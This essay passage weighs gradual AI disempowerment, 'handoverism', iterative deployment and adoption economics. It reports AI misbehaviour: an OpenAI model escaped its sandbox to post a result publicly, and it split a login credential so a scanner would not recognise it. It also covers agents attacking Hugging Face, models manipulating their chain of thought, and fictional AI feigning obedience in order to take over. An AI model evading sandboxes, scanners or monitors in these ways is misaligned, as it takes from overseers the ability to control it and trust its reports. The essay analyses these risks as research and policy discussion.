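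Dolfsma and Leydesdorff generalise the point. A lock-in lasts while two forces, such as the market and the technology, reinforce each other, and a third force, such as government policy, can upset it. Their paper includes a simple model of two linked processes that start almost level. Reinforcement, *D*, favours whichever is ahead, while decay, *a*, wears both down. From their equations, the gap *g* between the two changes at the rate

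(2*D* − *a*) × *g*.

If *a* is 0.3 a year and *D* is 0.2, the gap grows about sevenfold in twenty years. If *D* is 0.1, the gap shrinks to about a seventh over the same period. Two societies could therefore start with the same small gap and end up in very different places because reinforcement was weaker in one of them. Much of the debate about gradual AI catastrophe is over which of these societies ours resembles.

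### Two accounts of a gradual catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI catastrophes, caused by one abrupt event, from "accumulative" ones, in which many lesser harms weaken society until it collapses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her scenario for the second kind, in which AI systems manipulate people, make digital and biological attacks easier, extend surveillance, destabilise the economy and erode rights. None of these harms would end civilisation by itself, but each makes the others harder to deal with, as when people who no longer trust their government ignore its advice during a crisis. Eventually the harms combine in an irreversible collapse.

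In her scenario, people would see plenty of harm, including the frauds, the attacks and the job losses. But different agencies would handle these as separate problems, and it would be hard to recognise that they were connected.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve human interests partly because they need people. If AI can do what people now do for them, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, even if no AI system ever rebels.

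Companies need workers and customers. As AI replaces workers, wages make up a smaller share of total income, so people have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what people want. AI also takes over more of the decisions about what to produce.

Culture has so far depended on people to create and spread it, so an idea that badly harmed everyone who adopted it would have trouble surviving. AI systems that write stories, make arguments and keep people company could spread ideas without that check, and could exploit human weaknesses.

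Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A state that collected its taxes from AI companies and used AI for administration and policing would depend much less on its citizens' consent. Elections might continue, but voters on either side would have less power to make the government listen.

These changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and shape public opinion, and a public that has grown used to AI is less likely to vote for limits on it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the eventual loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, treats this loss as the default outcome even if developers get AI to do what its users want, because people would voluntarily keep giving it more power. Mowshowitz thinks humanity would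 probably not survive for long afterwards.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compares humanity with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Their decline shows that a powerful group can lose its position without a decisive defeat. But most aristocrats remained comfortable, and those who overtook them were humans with similar needs, so the comparison is weak evidence for a catastrophe.

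### The missing resistance

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both accounts leave out conflict. He argues that they include plenty of feedback that makes things worse (reinforcement, in the coupled model above) but almost no feedback that slows things down (decay). In both, people are onlookers who slide towards disaster without organising against it.

Jedlička has good historical reason to expect otherwise. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology,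 and radicals who have lost work or autonomy because of it.

Jedlička also doubts that people would lose influence everywhere. The United States, China and the European Union have very different laws and institutions, so a loss of influence in one need not spread to the others. People may also act before AI reaches the feared level of ability, so predicting disempowerment could prevent it. He calls the point at which the mere expectation of superhuman AI changes how people build or govern it a "social singularity".

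Some of this resistance is already visible. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and only 14% were comfortable with one nearby. Much of that opposition is about electricity bills, but it could still slow AI development because the industry needs data centres.

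Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but it is weaker against the claim that resistance could fail. The Luddites lost, and he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. Screenwriters could stop production in 2023, but their strike would have done the studios little harm if the studios had been able to make equally good programmes without them. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will lose this leverage. They also briefly consider revolt, and expect that a state with AI-run security forces could contain it.

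Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while institutions still need people, but fewer people will have suffered enough by then to join it. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest broke out, that suppressing the unrest could entrench the existing order for decades, and that societies' past success at correcting themselves does not guarantee that they could do so against an AI cleverer than they are. Even if his critique is right, a gradual loss of influence could still become permanent if people object too late or in too few places.

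### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued since 2020 that people preparing for advanced AI should focus less on when it transforms the economy than on when they lose the ability to affect the outcome. That point of no return could come first. Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, now leads the AI Futures Project, whose draft *Types of Handoff to AIs* explains how that point could pass unnoticed.

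The draft distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a *trust handoff*, AI systems become able to seriously harm the people who rely on them, and those people must trust the systems not to do so. In a *decision handoff*, AI systems make the decisions, either formally or because people approve whatever the systems recommend.

Both already happen on a small scale. A programmer who lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write most of a program has handed over some trust, because they might not notice if it inserted a security flaw. If the programmer also stops choosing how to organise the program and accepts nearly every suggestion, that is a small decision handoff.

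For the large versions, the draft uses *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario that the group published in 2025. In September 2027 of the story, thousands of copies of a system called Agent-4 do the leading company's programming, help with its network security and advise its executives. The company then lets Agent-4 design its own successor. If Agent-4 is disloyal, it and its successors could end up controlling the world. In one of the scenario's two endings they do, and the draft places the point of no return at about the time the company lets Agent-4 begin this design work. But the AI systems pretend to be obedient, so chief executives and politicians keep debating what to do for several months and giving orders, which the systems follow.

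In the other ending, the company catches Agent-4, shuts it down and builds safer systems to replace it. The decision handoff comes much later. By July 2028, a committee of people has formal authority over the systems that run American policy, but it has stopped objecting to their proposals. Whenever it objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why the committee was wrong, and the committee ended up agreeing. The draft compares the committee to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is law, but the way to learn whether the kingdom will go to war is to study the vizier.

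A requirement for human approval may therefore let officials sign off on every decision yet leave them unable to resist if the AI turned against them. Kokotajlo's group expects most powerful organisations to make roughly this mistake, trusting AI systems too early but delegating decisions to them too late. For instance, an organisation might let AI systems control the data centres they run on, while still requiring a person to approve routine choices that the AI makes better.

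People can have reasons to hand over trust to an AI deliberately. Two governments in an arms race might distrust each other's promises but both trust an AI designed to enforce a treaty. People might also judge that every alternative is worse. The draft generally advises handing over trust only with good evidence that the AI is trustworthy, and warns that even a trustworthy AI could have the wrong goals to be put in charge. A charity might likewise reject an honest candidate for chief executive because the candidate has the wrong goals for the job.

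One reader of the draft found the idea of a trust handoff too vague to be useful. For example, a company's employees could destroy the company if they all decided to, but it would be strange to say that the shareholders had handed trust to them. The reader also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing over trust.

The second comment is a criticism of the terminology, but it also describes the danger of a gradual path well. If nobody experiences the handoff as a decision, nobody will stop to consider refusing it. The first comment is a more serious problem for the concept, because people can't use a point of no return as a trigger for action if they can't locate it. The reader suggested looking instead at how much oversight people have, how good the checks on AI are, and whether power is concentrated in one system or spread among several competing ones.

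### Who can still say no

In *Who Can Say No?*, the Rosenbackes argue that people give control away one delegation at a time. They assess how much control people still have by asking who can detect a problem and who can challenge, stop or reverse a decision.

People can lose some of these abilities while keeping others. The programmer in the earlier example can stop using Claude today. Reversing the delegation is harder because the programmer would have to understand a large program that someone else wrote, and detecting a well-hidden flaw may be impossible. The committee in *AI 2027* still has the formal power to stop a policy, but it can no longer mount a challenge that it expects to win. Checking only for a working off switch would miss the loss in both cases.

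One ability can also be useless without another. OpenAI could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it did not know what they were doing.

The questions also suit a slow process better than looking for a single moment of handoff does. An organisation can answer each question with a name, write the answers down and ask again a year later. If the first list names a person for every question and a later one names "the monitoring model" for two of them, the organisation has changed, even if nobody remembers deciding on it. The weakness is that people may overestimate their ability to object, as when a committee that has agreed with an AI fifty times in a row sincerely believes that it could have disagreed.

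### The dispute over handoverism

In the autumn of 2026, people at the leading AI companies began arguing in public about "handoverism", the view that humanity should entrust the direction of its future to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked it in a lecture at Harvard in October. He published the text in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

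Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, uses "silent consensus" to mean a widespread belief in the industry that AI will take over running companies and governments. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He said he opposes both the outcome and the sense of inevitability.

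Ball's main evidence is that the predicted displacement is late. He argued that if someone had described today's AI to believers in the consensus five or ten years ago, they would probably have expected far more unemployment and far less human control than there is. That is a fair point against confident forecasts, but it has little bearing on trust, which people can place in AI while they are still employed and giving the orders. Ball also admitted that he could be wrong, and said that if companies run by AI began to outperform those run by people, society might have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism.

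*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes the same fatalism in conversations in San Francisco. An employee of a major AI company told Teslo that humanity's permanent disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, though he thought it much better than extinction. He saw no other outcome once superintelligence arrived, and believed that nobody could now prevent its arrival. Others actively favour a handover. Teslo cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people had first satisfied themselves that it shared their values. She asks how anyone could establish that it did, and when most of humanity would have consented.

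The belief that continued AI development is inevitable can help make it so. If each developer expects the others to continue whatever happens, stopping alone looks pointless, so each continues and confirms what the others expected. Teslo has also said that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. This resembles the smoke-filled room, except that many of the people in it have already said they smell smoke but doubt that anyone else will leave.

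Anthropic became the centre of the dispute on November 25. Mills (2026), in the Axios news article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a common view inside the company that people should give superintelligent AI some power to make decisions. Supporters argue that people should drive less once statistics show that driverless cars are safer. Similarly, they say, once AI is better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse its control.

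The comparison works only up to a point. Good safety statistics are a reason to let AI drive while regulators can still take it off the road, but a much weaker reason to let AI do the regulators' job. Nobody outside the system could then act if the statistics got worse.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he suggested that AI systems might lead scientific research and give orders to people, and that they might distribute resources in one possible future economy. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

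Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. Castro reports that he opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task from beginning to end. According to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different.

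Not everyone accepted the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observed that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. He had acknowledged that AI that builds its own successors might need limits, but had not said where they should be. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other leaders of Anthropic have been much more explicit. Williams also repeats Teslo's estimate, based on impression rather than a survey, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover.

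By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything he knows of Amodei's public record. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubts went through full corporate approval.

Amodei's sincerity matters less than it might seem, because a person can honestly oppose government by AI and still support giving AI one more task, and a gradual path consists of such tasks. Designing a cancer drug is plainly a task and making law is government, but deciding which patients get a scarce treatment, or which tax returns to investigate, is somewhere in between. His distinction between tasks and government is therefore blurry. It could still support a firm limit, but somebody would have to choose one and defend it, and so far he has not.

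His rivals have the same problem. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", but his company is building systems that do more and more work without supervision.

Mowshowitz thinks the companies actually have no plan. He argues that most of their leaders know people don't want a handover, and that they talk about control and democracy in the hope that somebody, perhaps with the help of wiser AI, will think of something better. He considers every alternative he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

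That may be too pessimistic, since people have had little time to develop the alternatives. Mowshowitz discusses one from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of dangerous ones. Barak does not think the world is on course to achieve this. It would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and he does not know of a good way to set one or make companies follow it.

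## The case that gradual progress makes correction easier

OpenAI defends iterative deployment with much the same argument Collingridge made for small, correctable steps. The company releases a system, finds out what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next one. On this view, gradual progress is the best protection people have.

### Learning from each release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, argues that because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, developers cannot expect to work out the right rules in advance. If they keep their systems to themselves until AGI is ready, society may have only one chance to handle it well. A gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and harms, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes are fairly low.

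Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied the strategy to a view of how AI progresses. It argued that if AGI arrived in one jump, developers could only practise for it, by treating today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it held back GPT-2, an early text-writing model, for fear of misuse. But if AGI is one point in a long series, each system is the best source of lessons about the next, so releasing it helps make later ones safe. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, he says the approach has become the industry standard.

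An episode from 2026 shows the method working. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company first gave to a limited group of its own staff. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met the limits of their sandbox, the closed computing environment they run in. This one often kept trying. In one case, it was told to post a result only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and also posted the result on a public website. In another, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential in two and reassembled it later so that the scanner would not recognise it.

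OpenAI's earlier tests had caught none of this. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole course of action instead of judging one step at a time. When staff replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. Few outsiders were affected, because the trial was small and inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now also stage some external releases, giving models to selected partners first.

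Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, thinks the strategy misplaces the burden of proof by leading the company to favour releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). Someone can agree that developers learn a great deal from release and still want them to show beforehand that a model is safe enough. OpenAI has since moved some way towards his position. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

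### Trading time now for time later

In 2023 OpenAI also thought the safest course was for AGI to come soon and for the *takeoff*, the rise from the first AGI to far more powerful systems, to be slow. A forum post from that year, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, reconstructs the argument. Its two writers had no contact with OpenAI's leaders and did not fully accept the argument, but they tried to state it as OpenAI would.

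1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast or jumpy one. Safety work and regulation can keep pace, and developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.
2. Such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon.
3. Time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can study very capable systems and governments tend to respond to what they can see.
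4. People can get through a slow takeoff safely.

The second step depends partly on *compute overhang*, existing computing power that developers are not yet using to train AI. If chips pile up during a ban on large training runs, for example, AI could leap ahead when the ban ends. Using the chips as they arrive keeps each advance small. The post also suggests that developers could agree on a slowdown more easily in 2023 than later, because there were only a few leading laboratories, all Western and most openly concerned about the risks.

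The third step implies that a pause can do harm. One reader of the post guessed that pausing for six months now would take about three months away from the later period, when AI was more advanced. The pause is then worthwhile only if a later month is worth less than two present ones. Another reader thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, the effort to make AI act as people intend. If both are right, the pause would gain six months now but lose three later months worth thirty present ones. Whether a pause would help depends on these two numbers, and both are guesses.

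A third reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies that bring AGI forward are certain to lose time and can only hope to regain some of it later. OpenAI itself expected that even a transition that started slowly would happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", which strengthens the objection. If so, most of the extra time would come early in the takeoff, when the systems available for study still differ most from the ones that matter.

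### No critical point

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no level of capability at which it becomes infeasible for people to stay in control.

They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders knew they had succeeded and whose effect on the world was immediate. They argue that the arrival of AGI would not be obvious and that its effects would take time. Electricity and computers took decades to spread because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise around them. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it mattered because it continued for decades. If AI spreads in the same way, people will have many years to notice its effects and adjust the rules.

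Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about control on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is how well a system can carry out a task, and power is how much change its surroundings allow it to make. An AI might know enough to replace a medical researcher, but it cannot run large experiments on patients unless people let it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a rise in capability does not by itself take control away from anyone, because people decide what to allow. They expect companies to have strong business reasons to keep overseeing their AI, and want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

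Experience supports the view that AI can pass major milestones without sudden upheaval. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recalls that AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and "not much about the world changed". People had talked about that moment for decades. But someone who worries about gradual paths could cite the same episode, because nobody treated it as an occasion to decide anything.

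The distinction between capability and power has held up less well. OpenAI's long-running model got out of its sandbox and the agents of July 2026 got into Hugging Face without anyone's permission, because they were good at finding weaknesses. A barrier that holds one system may not hold a more capable one, so people have to keep rebuilding them as AI improves. There could therefore still be a critical point at which AI gets better at evading restrictions faster than people get better at building them.

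Narayanan and Kapoor allow for one exception, which is that AI might speed up its own development without limit. They doubt this could happen, because research also needs real-world data, money and computing power, but they accept that they could be wrong and want early warning systems for it. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue into such self-improvement (Pachocki, 2026, in *An Alien Mind*). Adoption could still be slow if that happened, and a company could lose control of the systems in its own data centres while most offices were still learning to use older products.

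### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists have a general argument for taking small steps before large ones. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in the United States, and separately Claude Henry in France, showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, people who plan for the average outcome will commit too readily.

Suppose a government could dam a valley for a benefit of 10 this decade and 10 the next. The untouched valley is worth 8 this decade. Next decade it will be worth either 0 or 18, with equal probability, depending on what biologists find there. That averages 9, so the dam looks better in both decades, and building it now brings 20. But a government that waits gets 8 this decade and can then choose. If the biologists find nothing, it builds the dam and gets 10. If they find something valuable, it keeps the valley and gets 18. The average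 of 10 and 18 is 14, so waiting is worth 8 + 14 = 22.

Without the biologists' report, waiting would have been worth only 18, since the government would build the dam next decade anyway. The chance to learn from the report adds 4 to the value of waiting, and this amount is called the *option value*. It depends on the report arriving before the decision and on the government acting on it, but not on any special fear of risk. A government that was going to build regardless of the report would do better to build now, which is worth 20.

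### How fast to adopt AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply this logic to AI. They imagine an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. A more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it.

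In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each quiet year is therefore mildly good news. By the model's formula, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, and would suffer yearly damage of one to five times their output. A sector should switch once its extra output this year exceeds

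(chance of a disaster this year) × (chance of being stuck) × (loss from being stuck).

Adoption should ideally start slowly and then speed up. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, with no sector switching for roughly the first 18. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The paper's most surprising result is that a technology that advances faster should spread more slowly. Its potential for damage also grows faster, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years sacrifices relatively little.

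The 60-year figure depends heavily on the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future gains and losses at 4% a year, barely above the 3.8% growth rate, so damage in the distant future counts almost as much as damage today. They warn against reading too much into the exact results. Their finding about companies is more robust. Firms bear only part of the harm they might cause, so they adopt the technology too early, and sometimes in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform could profit from disinformation that would be disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

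This supports gradual progress, but at a far slower pace than companies have chosen. It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) disputes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He calls it "lab learning" and thinks it suits products such as drugs, which researchers can test before sale. Some effects of AI appear only when many people use it and change their behaviour. Laboratory tests could show that AI writes good essays, but not what happens to schools when every student has it.

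Gans's model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*, and if AI is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The regulator thinks AI is harmful with probability *μ*. The wider the adoption in the first period, the likelier the regulator is to discover any harm before the second, and full adoption always reveals it. The second period counts for slightly less than the first, by a factor *δ*. If adoption is reversible, the regulator should allow full adoption at once as long as

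*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*).

(The draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus.) With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *δ* = 0.9, the limit is about 39%. A regulator who ignored the value of learning would stop at 25%, where expected damage equals the benefit. Between 25% and 39%, it is worth accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe.

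Irreversibility makes the regulator much more careful. With the same numbers, full adoption is right only if the chance of harm is below about 15%. At 20%, the regulator should allow about two-thirds of full adoption, and at 28%, about two-fifths. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the case for adopting early. Optimists here would adopt AI even without that chance, and pessimists would not.

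| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI widely | Stronger | Weaker for optimists, often stronger for pessimists |
| In the laboratory | Unchanged | Weaker for optimists, unchanged for pessimists |

Gans offers the best economic argument for learning through release, but it does not really support small steps. In his model, when adoption is reversible, the best first move is always to adopt fully or not at all, because people learn the most from the widest trial. Partial adoption makes sense only when people could not fully withdraw. Defenders of iterative deployment therefore cannot justify small steps by how easily people could reverse them. Gans also warns that by the time a harm appears, one design may be so far ahead that nobody can switch to a safer one, and he favours public funding to sustain alternatives.

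### What a pilot is worth

In both models, people who learn of a harm respond immediately wherever they still can. A small example shows how much depends on this assumption.

Suppose a technology is harmful with probability 0.2. Adopting it fully at the start yields 20 over two periods if it is safe and −100 if it is harmful. That is worth

0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4,

so it is better to abstain, which is worth 0. A pilot yields 2 in the first period. If the technology is safe, people continue and gain another 10. If it is harmful, they notice and stop in time with probability *q*, and otherwise lose 100. The pilot is worth

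2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − *q*) × 100 = 10 − 20(1 − *q*).

If people always heed the warning, the pilot is worth 10 and is the best choice. If they never do, it is worth −10, which is worse than adopting the technology fully on the first day, because they suffer the same harm and get less of the benefit. The pilot beats immediate adoption only if *q*, the probability that people heed the warning, is above 0.3, and it beats abstaining only if *q* is above 0.5.

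To heed a warning, people must notice the harm, agree to stop, and then stop in time. Suppose the chances of these steps are 90%, 70% and 70%, each assuming the previous step has happened. Although each chance is fairly high, together they make *q* only about 0.44, which gives the pilot a slightly negative value. But each increase of 0.1 in *q* adds 2 to the pilot's value, as much as the whole first period yields. Better monitoring can therefore be worthwhile even if it makes the pilot much more expensive.

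Both sides of the debate about gradual progress can accept this arithmetic, since they disagree about whether small steps raise or lower *q*. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 shows that *q* is not zero. But the company paused only after an attack on an outside firm, and a pilot is supposed to reveal the danger before such an attack happens.

The example also assumes that the pilot is harmless. If a harmful technology had a one-in-ten chance of doing its full damage during the pilot, *q* would have to exceed about 0.56, not 0.5, for the pilot to be better than abstaining.

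### Smooth causes, abrupt effects

Yudkowsky and Soares think a series of small steps could end in an AI takeoff without much warning. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI with a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one new neutron, and runs away if each leads to slightly more than one. Adding a little uranium moves the average smoothly from below one to above one without changing anything about the individual neutrons.

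A small change in the number of new neutrons per old one has a large effect. Suppose a reaction starts with a million neutrons and runs for a thousand generations. If each neutron is replaced by an average of 0.99 new ones, about 43 are left at the end, while an average of 1.01 produces about 21 billion.

AI might reach a similar threshold when each improvement in its ability to do AI research leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. The supplement also uses human evolution as an example. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger. They grew gradually, and at some stage a little more of the same kind of change produced a species that could go to the moon. The writers do not know which change mattered most, or how far AI is from such a threshold.

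Physicists crossed the nuclear threshold safely, in small steps. In 1942 Fermi's team built its reactor layer by layer, measured the neutrons as it went and pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. The method worked because the team knew what to measure and could predict roughly where the threshold was. The closest equivalent to the neutron count in AI is an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is far too uncertain to guide decisions. So the analogy is an argument that small steps give little protection to people who cannot measure how close they are to the threshold, rather than an argument against small steps themselves.

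Yudkowsky drew another analogy to nuclear physics in November 2026, after Anthropic's AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. The uranium was not yet weapons-grade, but the process that made it might soon produce some that was. He added that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in about 2035. That error of about nine years shows that steady improvement can bring sudden results. It is weaker evidence that a runaway is approaching, because a computer can check every line of a proof, while much of AI research involves judgements that nobody can check as reliably.

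Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI that far surpasses people to kill everyone, whether it reaches that level in a month or over decades. In their view, a slower path helps only if people use the time to stop or to find a way to make such AI safe.

### Whether the lessons carry over

Learning from weaker systems helps only if the lessons also apply to stronger ones. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that they do. In their model, the technology improves every year but whether it is dangerous never changes, so each year without harm is evidence about all later versions. If a new generation of AI can be dangerous even when earlier ones were not, a long safe record is much weaker evidence about later systems.

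OpenAI concedes part of this, describing insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. For example, staff had reason to think that its long-running model would stop when blocked, because earlier models had, but it did not. They still found this out through a limited trial. But the lessons of the trial were not applied everywhere they mattered. OpenAI published its account on July 20, one day before it admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. That attack began in a test of hacking ability, while the safeguards the company had just improved were for everyday staff use.

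Methods for monitoring AI can also become less reliable over time. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less dependable as models improve. Their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing it out. Developers who judged the method by how well it worked on earlier models would be too confident in it now.

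Pachocki argues that the main advances in safety, including chain-of-thought monitoring, came from work on more capable models, and he does not conclude that developers should stop learning by building. He considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But he worries that progress in making AI trustworthy may not stay far enough ahead of progress in making it capable. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards.

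## Thresholds set in advance and whether they are obeyed

People can avoid deciding under pressure by setting a threshold in advance, along with the action to take when they reach it. A threshold can be useful even if its exact position is arbitrary, but only if people act when they reach it. In aviation and spaceflight, which have decades of experience with such thresholds, skilled professionals have repeatedly exceeded their own limits.

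### Why pilots land anyway

Most airlines require pilots to break off a landing and go around if the approach is still "unstable" at a fixed height, commonly 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather. An approach is stable if the aircraft is on the right path, at about the right speed and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps set for landing.

Flight crews almost never go around (abandon the landing) when an approach is unstable. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around in only about 3% of those and land in the rest. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, the full account of the foundation's research, estimate very roughly that going around could prevent half of all accidents.

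To find out why pilots continue unstable approaches, the researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots worldwide. Each described in detail either the last unstable approach they had continued or their last go-around. If a pilot had recently done both, the researchers chose at random which one to ask about, so among these pilots, differences between the two groups should come from the situations rather than the kind of pilot.

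Pilots who landed had perceived much less risk, rating it 2.4 on average on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those who went around. Only 13% of those who landed remembered anyone urging the crew to go around, compared with 56% of the others. Fewer than half thought their company reprimanded pilots for landing from an unstable approach.

Many pilots later regretted the decision and agreed that they should have gone around. But they mostly described the landing as normal, and they thought their company's criteria were unrealistic. Pilots can easily forget their regret after a normal landing, and believing that the rule is too strict gives them a reason to ignore it next time.

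Pilots' private limits are often looser than the official ones. In *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around*, Smith, Jameson and Curtis (2013) asked 1,754 of the pilots how far outside the limits an aircraft would have to be before they would go around. At 10 knots above the reference landing speed, more than 80% saw no need to go around at 1,000 feet, and nearly one in five saw no need even at 50 feet.

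Pilots have some reason to doubt the rule. Most unstable approaches end safely, while crews report a potentially hazardous outcome in about one in ten go-arounds. In 16 years of records, just over half of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had flown a fully stable approach and got into trouble only at the end, so the rule would not have applied to them. But a pilot who uses a personal limit instead has to judge the risk while busy and already expecting to land, and the 97% of crews who continue include those on the most dangerous approaches.

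A couple of airlines told the researchers, off the record, that their compliance was close to 100%. If that is right, pilots can follow such rules, and compliance depends heavily on how a company manages them. Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic warnings, partly because a junior pilot then doesn't have to challenge a captain's judgement. They also want managers to set compliance targets and to follow up every unstable landing without punishing anyone.

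Their other main recommendation is to decide on exceptions in advance, which would make the rules more believable. Suppose a company requires a go-around if the wheels have not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Before the descent, the crew could agree to allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway but no exception on a short, slippery one. They would still be using their judgement, but before they were trying to save a landing.

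### How NASA came to accept O-ring damage

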